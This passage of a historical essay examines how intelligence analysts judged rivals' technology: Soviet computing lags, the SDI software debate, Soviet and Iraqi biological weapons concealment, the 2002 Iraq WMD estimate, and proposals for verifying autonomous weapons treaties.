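| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years | At least several more years |
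| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | Soviet output 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the non-Communist world's |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years | Several more years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years | About four more years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years | No separate figure |

CIA analysts based their estimates on the machines delivered, which kept them from relying on Soviet advertising. A brochure for the Elbrus-1, a large scientific computer, advertised configurations with up to ten processors and a speed of 12 million operations per second. As far as the CIA could learn, nearly all the machines delivered had one processor, for which the brochure claimed only 1.5 million. Soviet publications often credited the SM-4 minicomputer with 800,000 operations per second, but the CIA preferred another Soviet figure, 215,000. Analysts could not check such numbers on the newer Soviet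 mainframes because they had no direct access to them, whereas testers today can run two countries' AI models on the same tasks.

The method still depends on what analysts choose to compare. Bulgaria, a Soviet ally, began low-volume production of a 200-megabyte disk drive about four years before the Soviets announced theirs. The lag was therefore about ten years for Soviet industry but closer to six for the Soviet bloc, and a Soviet buyer might have cared only about the shorter lag.

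The size of the Soviet bloc's lag in magnetic tape drives depends on how the lag is defined. In 1984 the bloc's best drives matched equipment that IBM had first released in 1966, and the CIA called this an 18-year difference. That figure measures the age of the bloc's best technology, not the delay between IBM's release and the bloc's first delivery of a comparable drive. If the bloc had first delivered one in 1976, for example, the delay would have been ten years. Both figures are useful, but it would be a mistake to compare them as if they measured the same thing.

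The CIA could not calculate an exact lag when the Soviets had no equivalent of an American product, because there was no Soviet delivery date to compare with the American one. The first commercial American supercomputer, the Cray-1, reached a customer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, so it could only put the lag at nine years or more.

### What a delivery date leaves out

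This calculation gives one delivered machine the same weight as 100,000. DEC had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11 minicomputers worldwide by the end of 1981, while Soviet officials hoped to reach 1,000 machines a year in the equivalent series by 1982. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that the Soviet figure was two to three orders of magnitude lower, which would put it between about 60,000 and 600,000. Low volume also slowed Soviet improvement, because American manufacturers used large production runs to learn which steps were ruining their chips, and Soviet plants had less output to learn from.

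The quality of materials could be just as important. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which resists radiation and keeps its data when the power fails. At its rated capacity of 120 million bits a year, the plant would have made 180 million in its first 18 months. It made fewer than eight million because the Soviet metals supplied to it were poor. An analyst who estimated output from capacity, as American agencies had done with Soviet missile factories in the 1950s, would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 20.

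Copying American hardware could be slow. A study for Congress, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*, found that Soviet engineers took longer to copy an IBM computer than IBM took to develop it. The CIA thought that a team would need one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, but that a novice with one copy of a program could make more immediately. It estimated that the Soviets were five to ten years behind in large software systems and warned that stolen or purchased programs could close specific gaps at once.

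The effect of the computing lag on Soviet weapons was the hardest to judge. In 1985 the CIA had no information that any particular Soviet military system contained a Soviet microprocessor, though it assumed that firm evidence would eventually emerge. It was fairly confident that the lack of very fast computers had delayed, weakened or stopped work on missile defence and large command systems. It offered two explanations for why the lag had done so little visible harm to other weapons. Soviet designers were conservative and may never have needed better computers, or they may have asked for little because they knew their computers' limits. The analysts thought both explanations were partly true.

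Soviet long-range missiles show how a state can work around bad components. Their guidance computers were worse than American ones, so each missile carried three where the American Minuteman and MX carried one. Individual Soviet computers failed in test flights, but up to 1985 no test mission had failed because of them.

### Forecasts from 1985

The analysts expected the Soviets to build more and better chips over the next three years, start producing a new family of mainframes, and probably complete their first 32-bit minicomputer and first supercomputer, but still fall further behind in every area. DEC's first 32-bit minicomputer dated from 1978, and the CIA expected a Soviet one by the end of 1985. That was a lag of about seven years, compared with four to six for the 16-bit generation.

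The paper predicts in one place that the American lead will grow "slightly" over the rest of the decade, and in another that it will grow by one to three years by 1986. Three years was too high, because even if Soviet industry had made no progress after November 1984, when the CIA stopped adding information, it would have fallen only about two years further behind by the end of 1986. A lag measured by comparing products can change by more than that from one pair to the next, which is another reason to be careful about treating it as a country's position on a given day.

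The CIA was also unsure how precise its estimates of the Soviet lag were. The agency's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the hardware lag at four to ten years, eight months after the March estimate of three to more than ten. The difference is too small to base a decision on.

### How much computing in total

The Soviet Union's total computing capacity mattered for weapons design and scientific research, but it could not be determined from delivery dates or machine counts. The CIA estimated that the Soviets had built five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, about as many as the seven supercomputers Cray had delivered in an average year. But the agency did not regard the Elbrus-1 as a supercomputer.

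The CIA devoted a 12-page memorandum, *Total Soviet Computing Power*, to the subject in September 1986. Any estimate of total computing power has to weight each machine by its speed and allow for idle time. Idle time mattered in the Soviet case, where the CIA had found in 1985 that poor installation support and delayed maintenance often made computers less productive. Analysts who count AI chips today also have to estimate how much work the chips can do.

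A small share of a rival's computing power sounds far worse than a lag of seven or eight years, but both can describe the same situation. If total computing power doubles at a steady rate, then:

lag ≈ doubling time × log₂(US power ÷ Soviet power)

If total Soviet computing power lagged eight years behind America's, as some Soviet mainframes did, and American computing power doubled every two years, the Soviet Union would have had a sixteenth of the American total, because eight years allows four doublings. The two-year doubling time is an assumption, and with three years the share would be about a sixth. In either case, a lag that sounds tolerable can leave a country with a small fraction of its rival's computing power.

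In 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few, and that everyone else would face shortages. A national total is therefore weak evidence of what a favoured weapons laboratory had.

### From technology to weapons

In the summary volume of NIE 11-12-83, a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet military technology, US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet technology available for future weapons was about five years behind the West's overall. They judged that the Soviets led the world in chemical weapons and some directed-energy research but were five to 15 years behind in computing. They expected the computing lag to keep hampering missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, aircraft and command systems. The volume is reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83,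 Volumes I and II* (1984).

The agencies also estimated that the Soviets moved computer technology into deployed systems six years faster than the United States did, on average. This could offset most of a lag in the technology itself. If an American chip was ready in 1975 and took 12 years to reach a fielded weapon, the weapon would arrive in 1987. If the Soviet equivalent was ready seven years later, in 1982, but took only six years to reach a weapon, that weapon would arrive in 1988, one year behind. The average covers a lot of variation, and a simple computer is easier to field quickly than a complex one, but the estimate shows why the CIA's civilian comparisons could not establish how far the Soviets lagged in military computing.

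The agencies acknowledged that they did not fully understand where the two sides stood or how fast each was moving, and that they could not predict how much Western technology the Soviets would acquire. They also acknowledged that they had not studied future American advances at all. Intelligence agencies usually study only one country, but forecasting a gap requires estimates for both.

### A promise that nobody could check

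In January 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut military spending by 14.2%. In a report to Congress that April, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) calculated that the steps he had announced, such as troop cuts and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, would achieve less than half of that cut. The rest would probably have to come partly from military research. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*, the agencies said there was no real way to monitor reductions in research and development, so it might be impossible to tell whether Gorbachev had kept his promise.

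Moscow promised a 14.2% cut but did not say which year's spending it would cut from, whether it would adjust for inflation, or what the total was. The agencies put Soviet defence spending at 110 to 125 billion rubles, so the cut would come to between 15.6 and 17.8 billion, about the same as the 15 billion ruble gap between their low and high estimates. They might still have detected a change if their errors stayed the same from year to year. Troops leaving a garrison would have helped to confirm it, but satellite images would not have shown that a laboratory had lost a seventh of its budget.

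### How the estimates held up

In 1964 the CIA was right about Soviet theory. Ayzerman's potential functions became one of the ideas behind the support vector machine, a classification method that researchers used widely from the 1990s. But the agency was wrong to expect industry to follow. Because the problem was in the factories, reading more journals would not have corrected the mistake.

The 1985 forecast of a persistent lag was much more accurate. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* recounts that in April 1987 Gorbachev was still calling supercomputers a top priority for Soviet science and the economy. The country had not caught up when it dissolved in December 1991. The analysts were less accurate about breakthroughs. They gave the Soviets about an even chance of a major one in fields such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current, but none closed the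 gap.

The CIA's record on Soviet computing looks good compared with its wider record on the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Releases Secret Cold War Documents About Soviets* (2001), the 859 documents the agency released in March 2001 showed that American analysts had overestimated Soviet power. Computing was probably easier to judge because many Soviet machines were copies of products Americans knew well, and because the CIA looked at what customers had received instead of what factories might produce. These reasons support the direction of the estimates more than the exact figures, since comparing a different pair of products could change the estimated lag by several years, and the analysts knew much less about military computers than about civilian ones.

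The 1983 estimate had a different weakness. The agencies described the Soviet economy's problems accurately, but treated them as a limit on how fast Soviet technology would advance and not as a threat to the state that paid for it. They projected Soviet weapons through 1995 and thought the Soviets would "almost certainly" keep up their heavy spending on weapons research even if the civilian economy got worse.

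## Star Wars, Soviet biological weapons and Iraq: three errors and their lessons, 1983 to 2005

In 1983 American intelligence agencies expected weak computers to keep hampering Soviet missile defence. That March, President Reagan announced an American missile defence plan that would demand more of computers than any earlier project. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its designers hoped to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with lasers, interceptors and other weapons, many of them in space. The plan was public, but there was no working system to assess.

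### Software that nobody could test

The defence needed software to detect an attack, calculate the path of each missile, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' experience of software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the SDI office on this software. He resigned in June 1985 and gave his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

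Parnas began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a bridge safely carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will carry 15, because a small change in load causes only a small change in stress. A program can give the right answer for 10 and for 20 and still fail at 15. It also has too many possible states to test them all. Programmers therefore release software with errors and correct them as they turn up.

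Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Missile defence would give programmers no chance to fix software in the field like this, because the war might be over in an hour or so. Nobody could stage a realistic rehearsal either, since the attacker would choose the decoys and could change them on the day. The enemy would also attack the computer network itself, and in Parnas's experience software had coped with breakdowns only where they were rare, independent of each other and predictable from past ones.

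Engineers need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system works at least 99% of the time, because a system that works exactly 99% of the time would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. Star Wars engineers could not run any such trials against a full-scale nuclear attack.

Parnas also considered two possible remedies. One was to prove mathematically that the program was correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and researchers have since verified far longer ones. But his other objection still holds. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a reliable specification for an attack that the enemy had not yet designed. The other remedy was AI, which at the time often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb. Parnas examined some of these closely and found that they handled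 a few obvious cases, which made for spectacular demonstrations, while their developers left the rest to future researchers. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys.

SDI's defenders disagreed. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science made it impossible to verify even the most complex programs. The rest of Parnas's panel, known as the Eastport group, concluded that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control. Small groups of weapons would operate largely on their own, so engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. But this inference holds only if the groups fail independently, and a decoy that fooled one group would probably fool the others.

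McCarthy was writing about whether a correct program could exist, while Parnas worried mainly about whether anyone could know they had one. Reagan's goal required that knowledge, because a country that stops relying on nuclear deterrence has to trust its defence to work the first time. Even an unreliable defence would meet the more modest goal of complicating an attack, since the attacker cannot rehearse against it either. But a foreign government judging the larger promise should have looked for trials against decoys the designers had never seen, because successful laser shots at familiar targets would have been poor evidence.

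### How Moscow judged SDI

The Soviet response is now fairly well documented. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. The papers show that Soviet officials judged American intent and technical feasibility separately, and that the two judgements had different effects.

Soviet leaders almost immediately accused Washington of trying to weaken their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. The plan seemed to fit a pattern, because new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe and the United States was modernising its other nuclear forces. Even an imperfect defence was enough to cause this worry. For example, a defence that could stop 500 warheads would barely matter against an attack with 8,000, but if an American first strike had left the Soviets with only 600, the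 same defence would reduce their retaliation to 100.

Officials set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to judge feasibility. Soviet laboratories had been working on lasers and other beam weapons for years, with mixed results. The commission concluded that prototypes of such weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000.

Despite this sceptical judgement, the Soviet defence industry asked for money to match SDI. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one mainly for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed its own defence, but nobody committed to deploying one. According to Podvig, many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and the space programme included virtually every Soviet satellite and launcher then under development. An American analyst who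 saw the total budget would have greatly overestimated how much of it was a response to SDI.

Skif, a Soviet spacecraft meant to carry a laser for attacking satellites, shows that an impressive project can still be far from producing a weapon. Work began in 1976, but by 1984 there was still no suitable laser. The leadership then ordered the industry to fly a mock-up early. By the launch in May 1987, officials had cancelled most of the planned experiments, apparently because the tests might damage arms control talks. A software error in the guidance system kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit.

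After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Soviet planners concentrated on getting their missiles through whatever defence the Americans built. Engines that burned out sooner would give the defence less time to fire. Rotating a missile would stop a laser from heating one spot. One study proposed fitting a heavy missile with eight separate second stages to turn it into many targets early in its flight. Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The Soviets never carried out the main missile countermeasures, but Podvig argues that having the plans made leaders confident enough to negotiate cuts in their own missiles.

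Podvig concludes that SDI mostly complicated arms control and did not bring the end of the Cold War closer, although some historians credit it with convincing Moscow that it could not afford another arms race. His documents are strong evidence about weapons decisions, but weaker evidence about how SDI affected Mikhail Gorbachev's general view of the Soviet economy. They do show that a state may respond to a rival's technology at great expense, despite expert doubts about that technology, if a domestic industry benefits from the threat.

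### Biological weapons in civilian institutes

While Moscow was protesting about an American missile defence that had not been built, it was hiding its own biological weapons programme. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous germs for protective and peaceful purposes, and it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, but in the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes and factories did real pharmaceutical work alongside weapons research. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

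Satellite photographs of the buildings could not show what was growing inside. The best clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. In 1992 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and animals had died in villages further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not explain. A list of the victims' daytime locations would have exposed the false explanation in 1979, but only the Soviet authorities could have compiled one.

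Defectors provided information that satellites could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and explained that the civilian network had a military purpose. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, followed him to the West in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. British and American officials used Pasechnik's information to press Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where they saw equipment that their hosts could not convincingly explain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

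The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it knew little about the size of the Soviet programme or the role of the civilian institutes. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis therefore slightly overstates the West's ignorance when he writes that for years it was unaware that the Soviet Union had continued its biological programmes.

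Counting equipment would not have solved the problem. In a hypothetical country, 200 plants grow microbes in large tanks, and five of these plants make weapons. All five have guarded fences and special air filters, but so do 30 of the other 195, because they handle dangerous germs for vaccines. An analyst who flags every plant with these features will flag 35, and only one in seven of those will make weapons. Checking stocks is little help either, because a small vial of living germs can start production. A state can therefore keep a plant idle, or use it to make something harmless, until it wants a weapon.

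Iraq did something similar at a plant called Al Hakam. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told inspectors that the plant made a biological pesticide and protein for animal feed. According to *Regime Strategic Intent* (Iraq Survey Group, 2004), Iraq had chosen this work as cover for the plant's role in its weapons programme. The pesticide is a bacterium related to anthrax, and producing it also preserved the skills needed to grow and dry anthrax spores. United Nations (UN) inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. The experience made analysts wary of innocent explanations, and Soviet success at concealment made them warier still, because they knew the Soviets had trained the Iraqis.

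### The October 2002 estimate

By 2002 the Bush administration was preparing for war with Iraq, and Congress insisted on a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). American agencies wrote one in a great rush and set out their main conclusions in its *Key Judgments* in October 2002. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handling nuclear matters. After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its former leaders.

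| Subject | US estimate, October 2002 | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Programme restarting, in most agencies' view; a weapon likely by 2007–2009 | No sign of a revived programme | Programme ended in 1991; no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Renewed production; probably 100–500 tonnes in stock | No evidence of a resumed programme; gaps in Iraq's accounts | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
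| Biological | Programme mostly larger than before 1991; mobile production units | No evidence of a resumed programme; gaps in Iraq's accounts | Programme abandoned in the mid-1990s |
| Missiles | Ranges above the permitted 150 km; up to a few dozen hidden Scuds | One type over the limit; its destruction under way | Iraq had developed missiles over the limit; no evidence of hidden Scuds |

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, although they admitted having little specific information about the chemical stockpile. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the programmes. Once analysts believed this, they no longer treated the lack of evidence as a reason to doubt that the weapons existed.

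The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought artillery rockets were far more likely. The presidential WMD Commission noted in its *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts called this a cover story. Most analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. They should have asked how much more likely the purchase was if Iraq was building centrifuges than if it was building rockets.

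Nearly all the information on mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American analysts received only summaries of German summaries, and only one American had met him. The WMD Commission also found that frequent reports to the president on the same subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

### What the inspectors' failure to find weapons was worth

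Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons. This was essentially true, but few governments believed it. By the end of February 2003, UN inspectors had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice at about 350 sites, and Iraq had almost always let them in promptly, according to Scoop. Their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 14 February that they had found no weapons of mass destruction. He added that the items missing from Iraq's accounts might not exist, but that Iraq had to provide the evidence, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. Blix said the same day that verification would take months, the United Nations reported.

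The inspectors left on 18 March, the day before the fighting began. They had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its prohibited weapons programmes, as Blix later confirmed in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

The inspectors' failure to find weapons should have lowered confidence without settling the matter. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts out 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, or odds of 9 to 1. If inspectors would miss such weapons 40% of the time, finding none cuts the odds to 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to 1, or about 78%. If they then find a key suspected site empty, and that is half as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't, the figure falls to about 64%. An analyst who assumes that Iraq can hide anything will stay at 90% however many searches fail.

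American and British agencies did not reassess their judgments when the inspectors found nothing. Jervis suspects that analysts knew their governments were committed to war and stopped looking hard at the evidence. He considers the failure to reassess perhaps the best sign of political influence on the intelligence. He and the WMD Commission both reject political pressure as the main explanation for the earlier errors, and Jervis notes that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war also believed Iraq had active programmes.

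### Intent mistaken for capability

Analysts had good reasons to suspect Saddam Hussein. He had used chemical weapons against Iran, and after the 1991 war inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than American agencies had thought. Analysts were determined not to underestimate him again. They were also largely right about what he wanted. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he meant to rebuild his weapons capability once UN sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. In Singer's terms, intent was high and capability was close to zero. Analysts inferred capability from intent, much as the US Air Force had done with Soviet missiles in 1961.

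Saddam's behaviour encouraged the mistake. According to Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, Saddam wanted other countries, mainly Iran, to think he had more weapons than he did (PBS, 2004). But to end sanctions, he had to show that the weapons were gone, and he never resolved this conflict. Some suspicious conduct had other causes. Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Engineers gave the tubes unusually precise specifications partly to compensate for faults elsewhere in the rocket, which they could not fix without quarrelling with one of Saddam's cronies.

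Jervis argues that the analysts' conclusion was wrong but more plausible than the truth. He thinks that even with better methods they would and should have judged that Saddam seemed to be pursuing weapons of mass destruction and probably had some. But they should have expressed much less certainty and explained how much they were relying on Saddam's past behaviour. The WMD Commission was harsher and concluded that the agencies could have come much closer to the truth. Jervis is more persuasive about October 2002 than about March 2003, when the inspectors' reports gave analysts a strong reason to reconsider.

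Jervis advises asking what else should be visible if a judgement is correct. A centrifuge programme needs many parts besides tubes, and he notes the lack of evidence that Iraq was seeking them. The estimate did mention magnets and machine tools, but the State Department's analysts thought their purpose was unclear. Mobile germ factories should have had safety equipment, but nobody saw any. Interviews with Iraqi scientists around the world also produced little. Each absence had a possible innocent explanation, but together they were significant enough to include in the estimate.

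### Changes in analytic practice

In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies. Until then the head of the CIA had also held that role, and in 2002 he had not known about the dispute over the tubes until the estimate was under way. The same law called for regular checks on analytic quality and for alternative analysis, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. The new director's office later issued standards that contain today's scale of probability terms and require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from assumption. These rules make weak reasoning easier to see, but they cannot supply missing facts. Israeli intelligence had already assigned a team to argue the other side on Iraq, and the team persuaded nobody.

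A November 2007 estimate on Iran shows the new style. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. They said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. That enrichment was continuing and could bring Iran closer to a bomb, so the main finding was less reassuring than it sounded.

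## Autonomous weapons: can anyone tell what the software does? 2013 to 2026

A drone that finds its own target may differ from one that a person steers by only a few files, which a technician can copy in minutes. An Iranian enrichment plant, by contrast, takes years to build, and inspectors can measure the uranium it produces. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons. By 2026 they had a working definition but no agreed way to check whether a weapon met it.

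### One drone, three programs

A small attack drone needs little more than a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge. In the simplest version, a pilot watches the video and steers all the way to the target. In a *lock-on* version, the pilot draws a box around a truck on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at whatever is in the box, even if jamming cuts the radio link for the last few hundred metres. In a *self-targeting* version, the software searches the video for anything that looks like a truck and draws the box itself. Only the self-targeting drone is clearly an autonomous weapon, because it selects and attacks a target without human intervention.

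Lock-on and self-targeting drones can have the same airframe, camera and processor. They may also share most of their code, since a lock-on drone may already run a recognition program that highlights vehicles for the pilot. A programmer could make such a drone self-targeting by letting it attack a highlighted vehicle without waiting for the pilot to click on it. Some drones could have both modes, and the crew would choose between them.

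An assessor therefore has to find out whether the drone can choose targets and whether it chose the target in a particular attack. Evidence on one question may be little help with the other. Access to the software might not settle either question. *AI Verification*, a report for CSET, points out that machine learning can produce code that even talented engineers cannot decipher (Mittelsteadt, 2021).

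### Proof that a person gave the order

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for a group of academics campaigning for a ban. They proposed that states keep evidence that a human being had ordered each attack, so that individual attacks could be checked. They did not ask states to prove that their weapons were incapable of autonomy.

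During an attack, the control system would store what the operator saw, what the operator did and when. It would run the record through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a different string. The state would keep the record secret but lodge the string with a treaty organisation. If the organisation later asked about the attack, the state would show inspectors the record, and they would recalculate the string. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the state lodged the string.

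A rival learns almost nothing from the string itself. Opening a record reveals much more, such as how sharp the camera is and how long the operator took to decide, though the state could ask for a delay until that information was out of date.

Inspectors would not need to open many records. If 5% of a state's recorded attacks had no human order behind them and the records showed this, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such attack about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But the state supplies the list from which the inspectors draw their sample. It could leave out the autonomous attacks, and the inspectors would notice only if they learned of them elsewhere, for example from the victims. A matching string also shows only that a record is unchanged, and the record could have been false from the start. Generating a convincing video of an operator at work was difficult in 2013 and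 is much easier now.

A software update could defeat the scheme by adding a mode in which the drone attacks without making a record. Jamming can leave even an honest state with an incomplete record. When a lock-on drone loses its radio link, the ground station stops recording, and any record of the last few seconds is stored on the drone, which is about to explode.

### Opening part of the machine

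Mittelsteadt concentrates on what a weapon can do. A drone consists of subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting, firing and so on, and Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors see only some of them. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need all of a drone's software, because any unseen part might hide an AI program that controlled the weapon.

The state could keep its secret subsystems closed, as "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that AI controlled everything inside them. The subsystems that must stay under human control, such as the one that releases the weapon, would be open "verification zones", where inspectors would read the code and trace where its commands could come from. The drone would pass the inspection if commands to fire could come only through open subsystems that led back to a human operator, and fail if one could come from a quarantine zone.

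This could work for a large drone that drops bombs, because releasing a bomb is separate from flying. It would work much less well for a drone that attacks by steering into its target, because the verification zone would have to include the camera, the recognition software and the flight controls, which are the parts its owner most wants to hide. Inspectors would also have to trace the order to fire past the drone's radio to the ground station, since software there could send it as easily as a person could. Their findings would apply only to the version of the code they had read, and an update the next day could let the navigation computer send commands to the firing circuit.

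Mittelsteadt suggests three further checks that deal with parts of this problem:

- Inspectors could look for AI chips and see which subsystems they control. This would reveal the layout of the electronics but not the code. An update cannot add a chip or a wire, so the check is fairly robust where there is no suitable chip. It fails if the drone already has one for some permitted purpose, such as navigating without satellite signals.
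- Inspectors could take a hash of the approved software and compare it with the hash of the drone's software later. The comparison reveals nothing about how the code works. However, it detects harmless updates as well as illicit ones, so every correction of a fault would need a new inspection. A cheat could also keep the approved file on the drone for inspectors to find and run a different one.
- A monitor fixed to the drone could record the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run code. This is called Van Eck radiation, after a Dutch engineer who showed in 1985 that a receiver could reconstruct a computer screen's picture from it. An unusual pattern would suggest that somebody had changed the software. But the same radiation may leak secrets, and an army at war is unlikely to let a treaty organisation's monitor fly on its drones.

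Mittelsteadt offers these mechanisms as a starting point for engineers and says that more research is needed on whether they are technically viable. The mechanisms are most plausible for a few large, expensive aircraft in peacetime. If an army uses thousands of cheap drones a day and changes their software to keep up with enemy jamming, an inspection's findings would be out of date almost as soon as it finished.

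### Limits that an observer can measure

States could regulate a weapon's hardware instead of its software, since a software update cannot make a drone carry a heavier bomb. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight or payload, or else restricting computing hardware. An agreement might, for example, ban armed uncrewed aircraft above a certain weight. Satellite pictures, sales brochures and wrecks would provide much of the evidence, so states would have to reveal little new information to their rivals.

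Such a limit reduces the damage that any one drone can do, whether or not a person is flying it, but it doesn't test for autonomy. States would have to give up useful remotely piloted weapons to be sure that no autonomous ones of the same size existed, and they could still build large numbers of small self-targeting drones.

A state could evade a limit on drone range with a software update. A drone with fuel for 60 kilometres might be useful only to 20, because its pilot loses the radio signal beyond that. An update that let the drone find its own targets would triple its useful range without changing anything an observer could measure. Negotiators would therefore have to limit fuel or battery capacity rather than the distance a drone normally flies.

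### Libya, Syria and North Korea

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people came from the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored an arms embargo. In March 2021, the panel reported on fighting a year earlier between the government in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Newspapers around the world reported that a robot might have killed people autonomously for the first time.

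The panel had good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, including photographs of a wreck. That was enough for its main job, because supplying the drones broke the embargo whether or not they were autonomous. But it published no evidence of which mode the drones had been in, such as flight records, recovered code or testimony from a crew, and a drone under manual control could have left the same wreck. The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

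STM, which makes the Kargu-2, had advertised the drone's machine learning and its ability to attack autonomously. After the panel's report, STM's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and a political reason to deny it, so neither statement deserves much weight. The drone may have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody has established that it did.

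Much better evidence exists for the Uran-9, a Russian uncrewed armoured vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles. It appeared in the Victory Day parade in Moscow in May 2018, and a deputy defence minister said the army had tested it in Syria. In June, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference. Operators had lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings they could control it only from 300 to 500 metres away, rather than the planned several kilometres. Its sights could not find targets beyond about two kilometres, its cannon failed to fire several times, and it could not shoot accurately on the move. Anisimov thought such vehicles would not be ready for ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years.

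This account is credible because it embarrassed the speaker's own institution. A state with an excellent vehicle would have had no reason to let an official describe it this way, but it might have paraded the Uran-9 however well it worked. The manufacturer later said that it had corrected the faults, but that claim deserves less trust without results from another trial. The Uran-9 depended on remote control, so the trial in Syria revealed little about Russian progress in autonomy. The trial did show why Russia would want more autonomy, since a vehicle that could operate by itself would have been less affected when the radio failed.

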